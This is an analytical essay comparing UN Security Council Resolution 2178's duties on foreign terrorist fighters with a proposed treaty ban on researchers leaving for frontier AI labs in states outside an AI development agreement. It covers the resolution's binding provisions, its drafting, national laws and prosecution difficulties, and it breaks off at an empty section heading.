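# Foreign fighter obligations as a precedent for barring nationals from joining foreign AI labs

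## What is a foreign terrorist fighter, and why compare one with an AI researcher?

Some researchers have proposed an international agreement that would limit the development of the most capable AI systems. The agreement would bind only the states that joined it. Frontier AI labs, the organisations that build these systems, depend on a fairly small number of skilled people. A researcher whose work had become illegal at home could move to a state outside the agreement and resume it at a lab there.

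In September 2014, as thousands of volunteers were leaving to join the armed group Islamic State in Syria and Iraq, the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 2178, which required every member state to make it a crime to travel abroad for terrorist purposes. It is probably the best-known case of the Council telling states to control where their nationals go and for what purpose. That makes it an obvious model to consider for a personnel ban, a rule that forbids people under a state's jurisdiction to work for certain foreign enterprises.

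### Talent flight

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of one such agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs and forbid research that leads towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt the agreement does not yet exist.

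A week later the same team at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took up the objection that states would refuse to stop while others continued. An outside state could build ASI itself, give secret partners from member states an unmonitored place to work, or undercut firms that bear the costs of compliance. The team argued that "talent flight" makes all of these problems worse. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a programme in an outside state gains disproportionately from hiring a handful of them. The state they leave loses their expertise because it kept its promise. A government that expects this has another reason not to join.

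Scher and colleagues added up the contributors whom developers had credited on six AI models and got 2,708: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 for three Chinese models together. Allowing for firms such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for their contributors to be counted, they estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. They think the people who really matter number in the hundreds, but the evidence for this is thinner. It consists of common belief in the field and an interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who put at "sub-150" the number of people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. Both figures are rough, since contributor lists include people who did minor work and Luan was describing whom he would trust, not counting researchers.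 Still, even if the 5,000 is wrong by a factor of several, the occupation is small enough, the team suggests, for governments to follow what a good part of it is doing.

Nobody has measured this kind of talent flight, because there is no agreement for researchers to flee. The MIRI team proposes a do-not-assist rule, a treaty duty that would make it illegal for member states and their people to help banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved to an outside state would still risk arrest, and former AI developers would be offered funded places in safer work. A remark on the page of another MIRI post, about covert projects inside the coalition, draws the comparison with terrorism directly. Its writer expects peer pressure to hold most experts back, with added government efforts modeled on "how governments intervene on terrorist recruitment".

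### The travellers of 2014

People have long gone abroad to fight in other countries' wars, and some do so lawfully, such as the foreigners who join the French Foreign Legion. "Foreign fighter" is the general term for all of them. The Council uses the narrower term "foreign terrorist fighter" for a person who travels to a state other than their state of residence or nationality in order to commit, plan, prepare or take part in terrorist acts, or to give or receive terrorist training.

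The definition depends on the traveller's purpose. The traveller need not have fought anyone, and the Council required states to punish even people who tried to leave and failed. The traveller must also be a foreigner at the destination, so on a plain reading someone who returns to her country of nationality is not a foreign terrorist fighter, whatever she means to do there. For people with more than one nationality, the Council only urged states to take appropriate action. Applied to AI, this definition would leave a large gap, because a researcher who has studied and worked abroad may well want to go home, and home may be the outside state.

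The United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution Condemning Violent Extremism* (2014), the official account of the meeting of 24 September 2014, reports several estimates of the number of foreign terrorist fighters. Ban Ki-moon, the Secretary-General, cited an estimate by UN monitors that more than 13,000 from more than 80 states had joined Islamic State and the Al-Nusra Front, an Al-Qaida affiliate, as a result of the Syrian conflict. Barack Obama, who presided, spoke of around 15,000. David Cameron counted some 500 from the United Kingdom, and Tony Abbott at least 60 Australians. The United Nations' *Foreign terrorist fighters*, a page on the Council's counter-terrorism work, gives a later figure of over 30,000 people from over 100 states. Some of the increase may come from its wider scope, which includes Al-Qaida, Islamic State and associated groups across the conflict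 zones of the Middle East. Both UN totals estimate how many people had ever gone, not how many were there at one time.

The Council held that a purely domestic approach would not work. If a state's law punished only terrorist acts themselves, police could not have charged a would-be recruit at the airport, because the crime would happen later and in another country. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose country many recruits crossed on their way to Syria, told the meeting that the effort to stop them had to begin as soon as they left the countries they came from. Turkey by then had a no-entry list of 3,600 people. A transit state can turn back the people on its list, but it depends on the states of origin to supply their names.

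### What the Council can order

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Under the United Nations Charter, a decision on any matter of substance needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it.

Chapter VII of the Charter contains the Council's powers of enforcement. Before using them, the Council must determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*, a guide to the Council's practice, confirms this order. The Charter defines none of the three terms. A commentary in The National (2026) concludes that the power to say what counts as a threat is in practice inseparable from the interests of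 the five states with a veto. That is one writer's opinion, but it follows fairly directly from the voting rule.

Once the Council has made the finding, Article 41 allows it to choose measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport or diplomatic relations. The article's list is open-ended but does not include ordering states to create new criminal offences, and lawyers dispute whether the Council may make general law in this way. Under Article 25, members of the United Nations agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over conflicting duties under other treaties. For example, a state that had agreed by treaty to let workers move freely between it and its neighbours could not rely on that treaty to refuse a binding decision to keep certain workers at home.

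Article 25 covers decisions, so the Council's choice of verb matters a great deal. In Resolution 2178 the Council "decides" that all states shall make the travel a serious criminal offence and shall refuse entry to foreigners whom they have good reason to suspect of making it. It only "calls upon" them to make airlines hand over passenger information in advance. A state that ignores the decisions breaks the Charter, but ignoring the call is not a breach, or at least not a clear one. The distinction can be unclear because Article 41 itself uses "call upon" for the application of sanctions. In its advisory opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice judged whether a resolution was binding by its wording, the Charter provisions the Council had invoked and the surrounding circumstances.

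The Council gives its orders to states, and a state can punish only conduct over which it has jurisdiction, which is mostly conduct on its own territory. A state also has nationality jurisdiction, the right to regulate and punish what its nationals do abroad. The Council relied on both kinds in 2014, when it required each state to be able to prosecute its nationals wherever they set out from, and anyone else who sets out from its territory. If a Belgian living in Morocco left to join Islamic State, Belgium could prosecute her as a national and Morocco could do so because the journey began there. Similarly, India and the United States could each forbid an Indian engineer to leave a lab in California for one in an outside state. Once she had arrived, neither could arrest her without help, because a state's police have no right to make arrests on another state's territory, even of their own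 nationals.

### How far the likeness goes

Terrorist groups and AI labs can both draw people from many countries, and what those people do there may harm their home states, which have no power to act there. Those states can stop people from leaving or threaten to punish them when they return, but neither method works well if other states do nothing. A lab that cannot hire from one country can hire from another. This is the strongest reason for a duty that covers every state, and it largely applies to researchers as it does to fighters.

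A few thousand AI specialists, many of whom have put their names on published papers, should be far easier to watch than 30,000 volunteers whom nobody had heard of before they left. However, stopping nine in ten foreign fighters would have been a great success, while the same rate might not be enough for frontier researchers if the MIRI team is right that a few of them can make the difference.

Returning home also matters less in the researcher's case. Obama warned that foreign fighters were likely to return and carry out attacks, and those who came back were also the easiest for courts at home to try. A researcher could do the damage that MIRI fears without ever coming back, because it would come from the system she helped to build. The motives differ too. According to the UN, Islamic State played on grievance, alienation and a lack of prospects. An engineer would more probably leave for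 the salary and the computing power, so the MIRI team's idea of paying people to stay makes some sense.

A serious objection to the comparison is that terrorist acts are crimes everywhere, whereas AI research is lawful, well-paid work. The Council's 2014 resolution opened by calling terrorist acts "criminal and unjustifiable regardless of their motivations", and all fifteen members voted for it. The resolution added an offence of travelling to commit acts that were already crimes. A researcher who changes employers commits no crime by doing so, provided she takes no trade secrets or controlled technology with her. An AI agreement would make some AI research a crime in member states, but the same research would remain lawful elsewhere. This would make extradition difficult, because states generally extradite people only for conduct that both sides treat as a crime. A host state (the state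 where the lab operates) outside the agreement would have no such crime.

"Crimes everywhere" needs a qualification, because the Council never defined terrorism in Resolution 2178. Martin Scheinin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, objected at once. In a passage that the Charity & Security Network reproduced, he called the duty to criminalise "a handy tool for oppressive regimes". He imagined a country that counts non-violent campaigns for indigenous self-determination as terrorism. Training the campaigners, even in human rights, would be a crime there, and the government could say the Council had required the law. So governments agreed that massacres and hostage-taking were terrorism, but each decided for itself what else to include.

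AI might be the easier subject on this one point. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a numerical limit leaves a government less room to stretch the definition to cover its opponents. But their draft would also restrict research on better algorithms, which has no such measure.

Even with a sharp definition, the two cases would still differ most in whether the host government wants the foreigners to come. In 2014 Islamic State was fighting in Iraq, and the Iraqi government wanted the group's recruits kept out. Its prime minister came to the meeting and asked other countries to block their travel. The government of a state with a frontier AI lab would probably have invited the lab in, and would see each foreign researcher who arrived as a gain.

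## What does Resolution 2178 oblige states to do?

Most of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2178* (2014) is not binding. The Council uses the word "decides" to place new duties on states only in paragraphs 5, 6 and 8. Paragraphs 2 and 12 repeat duties from 2001 on border controls and help with criminal investigations. In most of the other paragraphs, the Council urges, encourages or calls upon governments to take steps such as exchanging information about fighters' movements and planning for those who come home. It also demands that all foreign terrorist fighters disarm, but this places no duty on governments.

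### Paragraph 5: the people around the traveller

Under paragraph 5, states must "prevent and suppress" the recruiting, organising, transporting and equipping of people who travel abroad for terrorist purposes, and the financing of their travel and activities. Besides criminal law, a government can use tools such as freezing a recruiter's bank account or taking down his website. The Council did not say how much prevention is enough, so it would be hard to show that a state had broken paragraph 5 unless it had done almost nothing.

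### Paragraph 6: the crime of travelling

Paragraph 6 requires every state to have "serious criminal offenses" in its law that allow it to prosecute and punish the traveller, anyone who pays for the journey and anyone who organises it. The penalty must reflect the seriousness of the offence, but the Council set no minimum sentence.

Strictly, this is a duty to have laws. A state that passes an adequate statute meets the new part of paragraph 6 even if it never charges anyone. States passed such laws quickly. Human Rights Watch (2016) counted at least 47 countries that had adopted laws or regulations since 2013 to stop citizens joining extremist armed groups, and traced most of these measures to the resolution. Paragraph 6 opens by recalling an older duty to bring to justice anyone who takes part in planning or preparing terrorist acts, but it is debatable whether a man stopped at passport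 control has yet done so.

Paragraph 6(a) defines the travel offence by four elements. The traveller must be either a national of the prosecuting state, wherever he starts from, or a person of any nationality who starts from its territory. He must travel or attempt to travel. His destination must be a state where he is neither a national nor a resident. His purpose must be one of those in the Council's definition of a foreign terrorist fighter, such as planning terrorist acts or receiving terrorist training. For example, if a Tunisian who lives in Lyon goes to the airport with a ticket to Turkey, intending to cross into Syria and fight for Islamic State, France and Tunisia must both be able to prosecute him.

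Flying to Turkey is lawful, so only the traveller's purpose makes the journey a crime. The Council did not require states to criminalise joining a group. It named Islamic State and the Al-Nusra Front as causes of particular concern, but paragraph 6(a) also covers a man who goes abroad alone, with no group in mind, to plan a bombing. A woman who moves to territory held by Islamic State to marry or work as a nurse is a harder case. She has clearly joined something, but under the wording a prosecutor would need to show that she meant to take part in terrorist acts or training. An offence written for AI researchers would more naturally depend on the job they take than on their travel.

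The rule about destination leaves out people who are going home. If the Tunisian from Lyon flies to Tunis to join a cell there, paragraph 6(a) does not require France or Tunisia to criminalise his journey. The same is true of a French-Syrian citizen who leaves Lyon for Syria, although the preamble urges states to act on such dual nationals. It does not mention people with a single nationality, like the Tunisian. What either traveller does in a terrorist cell is still a crime under ordinary law, and any state may write a travel offence wider than the Council's minimum.

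Paragraphs 6(b) and 6(c) cover people who help others make such a journey. States must punish anyone who wilfully provides or collects money intending it to pay for the journey, or knowing that it will. A father who sends his son money for what he believes is a language course therefore commits no offence. States must also punish anyone who wilfully organises or otherwise facilitates the travel, including by recruiting. Both rules apply to a state's nationals and to anyone who acts on its territory. They use the same definition of the traveller, so they also do not cover a recruiter who buys the Tunisian his ticket home.

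### Two omissions

Resolution 2178 does not define "terrorist acts", although the Council had described them in Resolution 1566 of 2004, as Martin Scheinin pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *Back to post-9/11 panic?* (2014). Under that description, an act must be a crime committed with intent to kill, seriously injure or take hostages, must aim to terrorise people or coerce a government or an international organisation, and must already be an offence under the international treaties on terrorism. Scheinin thought this description imperfect but the best the Council had produced. Repeating it in 2014 would have limited the abuse he feared.

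Bibi van Ginkel (2014) makes the same criticism in *The New Security Council Resolution 2178 on Foreign Terrorist Fighters*. She notes that the Council also left terrorism undefined in its 2001 resolution, which numerous states then used against their political opponents. She argues that by 2014 the Council could no longer use haste as an excuse. It may have omitted a definition to make agreement easier, since no government had to accept another's idea of who is a terrorist.

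The second omission is a human rights condition in paragraph 6, the paragraph under which people go to prison. Paragraph 5 requires states to act consistently with international human rights law, refugee law and humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The preamble does remind states that all counter-terrorism measures must comply with these bodies of law, and a court would probably read paragraph 6 in that light. Van Ginkel welcomed the references to international law, which were largely missing in 2001. Still, a binding order prevails over other treaties, including those on human rights, and a government looking for an excuse would find it easier to rely on paragraph 6 than on an order that contained its own limit.

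### Paragraph 8: refusing entry and transit

The third new duty falls mainly on the countries that travellers pass through or try to reach. A state must refuse entry and transit to anyone about whom it has "credible information" giving reasonable grounds to believe that the person is travelling for the purposes in paragraph 6. It may still admit a suspect for a judicial process, such as an arrest or a trial, and it need not turn away its own nationals or permanent residents. If Turkey has such information about a Belgian on his way to join Islamic State, it must refuse him entry and transit, but Belgium may let him come home.

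On the eve of the vote, Security Council Report's *Security Council Summit Meeting and Resolution on Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (2014) described this as the main innovation in the draft. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, also noted that people on the UN's Al-Qaida sanctions list could ask an Ombudsperson to review their listing, but it was unclear how someone not on the list could challenge the information that had led a border guard to send him back. Council members nevertheless seemed open to separate national systems, because these would identify fighters faster.

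The duty in paragraph 8 applies only when a state already has information about a traveller. Turkey had to act on the names that other governments sent it, but those governments were not obliged to share them, because the Council had only urged states to do so. The duty also covers only entry and transit, not departure. The resolution does not require states to take away their own citizens' passports, although the offence of attempted travel gives police grounds to arrest them at the gate.

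### What states already had to do

Much of this built on Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting lasted three minutes. The resolution bound all states, had no end date and was not limited to the group behind the attacks.

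| Subject | Duty under Resolution 1373 (2001) | New duty under Resolution 2178 (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Make it a crime to fund terrorist acts | Make it a crime to fund the journey |
| Recruitment | Suppress recruitment by terrorist groups | Prevent and suppress the recruiting, transporting and equipping of travellers; make organising their travel a crime |
| Leaving | Prevent the movement of terrorists through border controls and checks on identity papers | Make travelling, or trying to travel, a serious crime |
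| Arriving | Deny safe haven to those who plan, support or commit terrorist acts | Refuse entry and transit on credible information about the person's purpose |

The United States, which proposed the 2014 resolution, first presented it as an extension of existing duties. Its ambassador sent the other Council members a concept paper that proposed to "expand upon and clarify" the duties of 2001 (Samantha Power, *Letter dated 3 September 2014 from the Permanent Representative*, 2014). Three weeks later, Barack Obama told the Council that the resolution "establishes new obligations" (UN Security Council, *7272nd meeting*, 2014). The resolution mostly expanded the duties on recruitment and money, but the travel offence is new. The 2001 rules required states to punish people who took part in terrorism or paid for it, while paragraph 6(a) also requires them to be able to punish someone who has only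 set out.

In August 2014, the Council called upon states to suppress the flow of foreign fighters to Islamic State, the Al-Nusra Front and other groups associated with Al-Qaida. In September, Resolution 2178 required states to suppress such flows and extended the measure to all terrorism. Scheinin would have limited each new measure, wherever possible, to people associated with Al-Qaida.

### Drafting and vote

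The core of the resolution hardly changed between the first draft and the vote. Moore (2014), in *Draft U.N. Security Council Resolution on Foreign Terrorist Fighters*, quoted a definition of the fighters from the American draft that matches the adopted one. The draft described in the Associated Press' *Proposed UN resolution targets foreign fighters* already required states to punish nationals who travel or try to travel. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Backs UN Draft Resolution Against Islamic State Terrorism*, a Russian foreign ministry official calls the text acceptable "on the whole".

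The United States led two rounds of negotiations, which Security Council Report described as generally smooth. Members argued mostly about legal wording, such as the references to human rights law and the position of countries that share an external border, such as Europe's Schengen states. Russia obtained a passage on the abuse of refugee status. China and Chad wanted the text to spell out the principles of the UN Charter to stress respect for sovereignty, and Jordan wanted a mention of the burden on countries next to a war. Security Council Report attributed the ease of the talks to the subject, since terrorism was one of the few matters on which members agreed while the Council was deadlocked over Syria and Ukraine.

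The record of the unanimous vote lists 104 sponsors, more than half of the UN's membership, including twelve Council members. The other three, Argentina, China and Russia, voted for the resolution without sponsoring it. India, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Iran and Syria were not on the Council and did not sponsor the resolution, but it still binds them.

### Coming home

In 2014 the Council said little about returnees, the fighters who come back to their country of nationality or residence. It only called upon states to develop strategies for prosecuting, rehabilitating and reintegrating them. By December 2017 Islamic State had lost much of its territory, and the United States drafted a second resolution, 2396. The United Nations' *Security Council Urges Strengthening of Measures to Counter Threats* (2017) contains the full text and the speeches that followed another unanimous vote. France's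 ambassador told the meeting that some 700 French residents were still in Syria or Iraq and that more than 220 had returned.

Most of the new binding duties in Resolution 2396 are about detecting travellers. Airlines must send governments the identity details of their passengers in advance. In 2014 the Council had only called for this, and only for people on its sanctions list. States must also develop the ability to collect and analyse booking records, keep watch lists of known and suspected terrorists, and gather biometric data such as fingerprints and photographs. According to guidance from a Council committee a year after the resolution, few states had the money and expertise to run the passenger data systems, and there was no common international standard for deciding whom to put on a watch list.

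The Council again used weaker language for what states should do once they find a returnee. It called upon them to investigate suspects who enter their territory, to distinguish them from family members who may have done nothing wrong, and to consider prosecution, rehabilitation and reintegration. Russia's representative warned that rehabilitation must not replace criminal punishment, while Italy's welcomed the attention to reintegration. Egypt's regretted that the Council had not required states to give information on suspects to INTERPOL, the international police organisation. The United Nations now describes the strategies for returnees as "requirements" of the two resolutions, but in both the Council only called for them. The binding rule is still the one from 2001, which requires states to bring to justice anyone who takes part in or supports terrorist acts.

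The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee, which Resolution 1373 had created to monitor how states carry out their duties, provided more detailed advice. About 400 people from governments, international bodies, universities and civil society met in Madrid in July 2015 and drew up 35 principles. The committee added 17 more in December 2018. The United Nations' *Security Council Guiding Principles on Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (2019) contains both sets, known as the Madrid Guiding Principles and their Addendum. The principles are a practical tool and create no duties of their own.

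The principles are more lenient on returnees than paragraph 6 might suggest. They include a warning that rigid prosecution can be counterproductive. States should judge returnees case by case, on the risk and the available evidence, and should consider administrative measures or rehabilitation instead of a trial where appropriate. States should also have separate strategies for children, family members, people who gave medical or humanitarian help, and disillusioned returnees whose offences were less serious.

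On criminal law, however, the Addendum goes beyond the resolution. It lists planning and preparing to travel as a foreign terrorist fighter among the acts states are "required" to criminalise. Paragraph 6(a) of the resolution covers only travel and attempted travel, and the planning it mentions is the planning of terrorist acts. The Addendum also makes receiving terrorist training an offence in itself, whereas paragraph 6(a) covers travelling to receive it. A government relying on the Addendum could therefore arrest someone well before they reached the airport and claim that the Council had required it, which is doubtful. The Addendum does include a condition that paragraph 6 omits, that states must create these offences in compliance with human rights law.

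The Madrid participants also listed difficulties in prosecuting such cases, including how to prove the purpose of a journey and the intent behind preparations for it. They advised investigators to start collecting evidence from friends, relatives, social media and bank records before the traveller left.

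## How many travellers were prosecuted, and why so few?

There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of the foreign terrorist fighters who have stood trial. Partial figures, mostly from 2014 and 2015, suggest that dozens of states changed their laws, that perhaps only half of them had convicted anyone, and that most travellers never appeared in court in the country they had left.

Much of the evidence comes from the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), a UN body whose experts assess how states carry out the Council's counter-terrorism resolutions. Its three 2015 reports on Resolution 2178 are old, but they describe national laws in more detail than the UN's later summaries do.

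### Which states created the offence

CTED's first report, the UN Security Council's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2178 (2014)* (May 2015), covered 21 of the states that CTED considered most affected, including Turkey, Tunisia, Jordan, Indonesia and Pakistan. Sixteen of the 21 had no comprehensive offences for people who prepare at home for terrorist acts abroad, and many had not fully criminalised the journey itself. Only three had a specific offence of helping a foreign terrorist fighter to travel, while most of the others relied on general terrorism laws. The report came out less than eight months after the Council's vote, which left parliaments little time to pass criminal laws.

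In September CTED examined 32 states by region in the UN Security Council's second *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2178 (2014)* (2015). Four of them, Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia, were also in the first report, so the two reports cover 49 different states. None of the five Central Asian or seven East African states had written the travel offence into law. In the Maghreb, one of the four states had amended its criminal code and two were working on amendments. Few of the eleven Western European states had fully complied. CTED's last report of the year, the UN Security Council's *Third report on the implementation of Security Council resolution 2178 (2014)* (2015), covered seven more regions, and CTED still considered the lack of laws to prosecute these fighters a major shortfall in all of them.

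This seems to conflict with Human Rights Watch's count of 47 countries with new laws by 2016, mostly because the two bodies counted different things. Human Rights Watch counted any new law or regulation against joining extremist armed groups abroad, while CTED checked national law against each part of paragraph 6. Human Rights Watch would count a government that had made it a crime to fight in a foreign war, but CTED could still mark that government's law as incomplete because it did not cover people who travel for training.

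A state without the new offence could still prosecute travellers under other laws. In December 2014 CTED brought prosecutors from 21 states to a seminar in Malta. The UN Security Council's *Bringing terrorists to justice* (2015) reports that Turkish prosecutors relied heavily on laws against organised crime, Indonesian prosecutors on an offence of changing the constitutional system by undemocratic means, and Chinese prosecutors on immigration law. The participants concluded that they could charge many of these cases under existing laws, although new ones might help.

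It is hard to tell how many of the gaps of 2015 have since closed. CTED's most recent full survey appears to be the UN Security Council's *Global survey of the implementation of Security Council resolution 1373 (2001)* (2021). Drawing on that survey, a 2023 United Nations factsheet reported that many affected states had yet to develop or carry out comprehensive strategies for prosecution, rehabilitation and reintegration. A state can have a good travel offence without such a strategy, so this finding is weak evidence about criminal law. At a CTED session in December 2024 for the tenth anniversary of resolution 2178, an official of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, said that inconsistent legislation was still a significant barrier to enforcement. CTED's account of the session does not give the number of states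 that now have the offence.

### Counting the cases

*Countering Foreign Terrorist Fighters*, an undated update by the US-led Global Coalition against Islamic State from the early years of its effort, reports that 40 countries had passed new laws or updated old ones. Of these and other partners, 38 had reported arrests, 30 had brought charges and 20 had successfully prosecuted suspects.

The figures count countries, so a state that convicted one person counts the same as a state that convicted a hundred. The governments supplied the information themselves, and the page has no list of countries to check it against. Ten of the 30 countries that had brought charges reported no successful prosecutions. Some of their trials were probably still under way, so the number of countries with successful prosecutions will likely rise.

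Counts of people exist for some states. The prosecutors in Malta gave figures for late 2014, and CTED's December 2015 report lists the travellers each government officially acknowledged. The table adds one Kyrgyz case from the September report. "No figure" means none of these documents has one.

| State | Travellers, late 2014 | Travellers, December 2015 | Returnees, late 2014 | Court cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
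| United Kingdom | About 500 | 750 to 1,000 | About 250 | No figure |
| France | No figure | 500 | No figure | About 100 people prosecuted by October 2014, two-thirds of them in prison |
| Germany | No figure | 740 | No figure | No figure |
| Netherlands | Up to 160 | 200 | 30 | Charges of preparing or training to fight; no total |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | About 150 | 217 | 30 | No court decision yet under a law of June 2014 |
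| Kyrgyzstan | No figure | More than 350 | No figure | 14 members of one group convicted in 2014 |
| Tunisia | No figure | More than 3,000 | No figure | No figure |

France is the only one of the seven countries with a total for prosecutions. In October 2014 it had 72 terrorism cases linked to the war in Syria, roughly three times as many as a year before. Dividing the 100 people prosecuted by the 500 travellers would not give a reliable prosecution rate, because the 500 is from more than a year later. French law also allowed police to arrest people before they left, so some of the 100 had probably never reached Syria. The two-thirds in prison may include people awaiting trial. Still, France had clearly started earlier than most of its neighbours. According to information presented in Malta, there had been few convictions of foreign terrorist fighters in the European Union.

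The traveller counts are not strictly comparable either. The Dutch estimate covered people then in Syria and Iraq, whereas the Bosnian one covered everyone who had gone, including the dead. Finland had an estimated 52 fighters in Syria in late 2014 but 40 in CTED's list a year later. A count of everyone who ever left cannot fall, so the two numbers must measure different things, perhaps what the intelligence service believed and what the government was willing to confirm. CTED noted that too few states had answered its questions and that the data remained hard to collect.

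In Central Asia, the number of convictions is poor evidence of how many fighters were caught. CTED reported in September 2015 that courts in the region had convicted several hundred people of terrorist and violent extremist crimes in recent years, but it did not say how many of them had travelled. Most states there defined terrorism in vague, open-ended terms, UN human rights bodies had raised concerns about torture and unfair trials, and in some states as few as one in a hundred criminal cases ended in acquittal.

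The available information on sentences is mostly legal ranges. French prosecutors could seek 10 to 20 years for taking part in a terrorist conspiracy, and Bosnia's 2014 law allowed 5 to 20 years for fighting abroad. The sentences judges imposed are less clear, but some prosecutors in Malta complained that they were lenient. Neither the UN's 2023 factsheet nor CTED's account of the tenth anniversary adds a figure for prosecutions, convictions or sentences.

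### Suspects out of reach

Most travellers were abroad or dead when prosecutors at home might have tried them. Of the 150 or so people who had left Bosnia and Herzegovina by late 2014, about 30 had come home and 30 had died. Even if Bosnian courts had convicted every returnee, they would have convicted only about one traveller in five. British courts could have convicted up to half, assuming the 250 returnees were among the 500 travellers. A state can prosecute more people by arresting them at the airport, but then it has to prove what they were going to do.

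Some states can charge a suspect who is abroad. In May 2015 a senior commander of an elite police force in Tajikistan appeared in a propaganda video from Syria, where he had reportedly joined Islamic State. Tajik prosecutors charged him with treason, participation in a criminal association and illegally taking part in an armed conflict. On the same day INTERPOL issued a red notice, which asks police forces around the world to find and arrest a suspect. The notice could have led to his arrest if he had crossed a border under his own name, but no police force could reach him in territory held by Islamic State. According to the prosecutors in Malta, quite a few other states could not bring charges until their nationals returned.

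A ban on joining foreign AI labs would have the same limit, since a researcher who emigrates for good would be in the same position as the Bosnians who stayed in Syria.

### Evidence from a war zone

When a fighter came home, the evidence of what he had done was usually still in Syria or Iraq. Prosecutors normally obtain foreign evidence through mutual legal assistance, in which one state's authorities ask another's to interview witnesses or hand over documents. This was impossible with some destination countries. Collecting evidence on the ground was very difficult because the places where witnesses might be found were often battlefields. In a December 2015 report, CTED found that prosecutors in most of the states it had surveyed had difficulty collecting admissible evidence abroad or turning intelligence into evidence.

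The first sign that someone is planning to go is often intelligence, such as a report from an informant in the group or the group's intercepted messages. A court will usually want to know where such information came from, and the agency may prefer losing the case to revealing its source. Investigators in Bosnia and Herzegovina used intelligence indirectly. They treated the tip as grounds for tapping the suspect's telephone, watching him or secretly searching his home, and then took the resulting evidence to court. This works best before the suspect leaves, because the state cannot carry out searches in Syria.

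The prosecutors also described evidence they could gather at home. Many fighters kept in touch with friends and relatives, posted messages online and tried to recruit others. Several participants recommended storing this material in case the fighter returned. Financial investigations could also provide evidence. In one ongoing case, a tax fraud investigation had led to charges over five people's travel to Syria. The prosecution alleged that the group had set up a sham aid organisation as cover for the journey through Turkey. Another case involved people who had sent money to Al-Shabaab fighters in the Horn of Africa, and information from Kenya's anti-terrorism unit was crucial to proving the connection. Kenya's government was willing to help because it had no reason to protect the group.

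A foreign lab would leave much better records than an armed group does, including contracts, salary payments and probably published papers. But a host state that welcomed the lab would have little reason to hand over the documents, so prosecutors might have to depend, as they did in 2014, on what the suspect had told people at home.

The difficulty persists, and at CTED's anniversary session in December 2024 the UN's Office of Counter-Terrorism was still urging states to collect evidence effectively and work together across borders.

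### Proving why someone travelled

To convict someone of the travel offence, a prosecutor has to prove the traveller's intent, possibly before he has done anything else. Many suspects said they were going to deliver humanitarian aid, and some had only loose ties to a network or none at all. Prosecutors discussing such cases agreed that Facebook posts could help to show intent but might not sustain a case alone. They also discussed a family that had sold its property and was moving abroad illegally, having deliberately not applied for visas. Even this was not enough for a prosecution without other evidence.

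Some countries' laws let prosecutors prove something easier than a traveller's purpose. In the United States it is a crime to give material support, which is defined very broadly, to an organisation that the government has publicly listed as terrorist. Police can arrest a traveller once he has passed through airport security, and because the listing is public, a court can infer his intent from his support for the organisation. Bosnia's 2014 law required proof only that a person had taken part in fighting abroad, not that he intended any particular act.

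The drawback is that if having fought is enough to convict, the court need not ask which side a man was on or whether he meant to attack civilians. European Union states were more cautious. According to CTED's September 2015 report, they wanted offences to rest on observable conduct, to protect the presumption of innocence and freedom of movement.

Prosecutors did not always want to bring a case, even when they could prove it. Some travellers were 15 or 16 years old, and in many countries police could stop them at the border. In some places, a conviction could then carry a sentence of 15 years to life. Seminar participants doubted whether such a sentence was appropriate for a first-time offender who had got no further than the airport. They were also unsure what to do about wives who had followed their husbands, particularly where custom left them little choice. They suggested that in some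 cases it might be better to charge a person with crossing the border illegally.

### Late laws and weak prosecutors

Courts generally may not convict someone under a criminal law that did not exist when they acted. By the time the UN Security Council voted in September 2014, thousands of people had already left. The Bosnian law was three months old. France passed a new anti-terrorism act that November, and in May 2015 the Council of Europe adopted a treaty protocol that requires its parties to make receiving terrorist training a crime. None of these measures could make an earlier journey punishable. It is unclear how many cases failed for this reason, because many of the early travellers stayed on and committed other offences under laws that already existed.

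The same would be true of an AI agreement if its members punished only the act of leaving. Researchers who had already left would be safe from prosecution, and others who expected the agreement might hurry to leave. A rule against working for a foreign lab would apply to all of them from the day it took effect.

Prosecutors who fell back on ordinary offences, such as theft or fraud committed to pay for the trip, faced other problems. The penalties were often light, and another state might refuse to extradite because its own law had no similar crime or because the treaty between the two countries excluded political offences. The participants in Malta also thought that judges often took the danger less seriously than they did, and some suggested that judges needed educating about it, though judges could fairly have replied that they were sentencing people for the crimes charged.

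Many prosecution services were also weak. In May 2015 CTED judged that prosecutors were effective in only five of the 21 states it had reviewed, and that in the rest their effectiveness was "rather limited". In East Africa only two of the seven states had specialised counter-terrorism units for police and prosecutors, and investigators lacked money, training and equipment. The same resolution bound all seven states and France, whose investigators were then working on 72 cases.

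### Prisoners whom nobody tried

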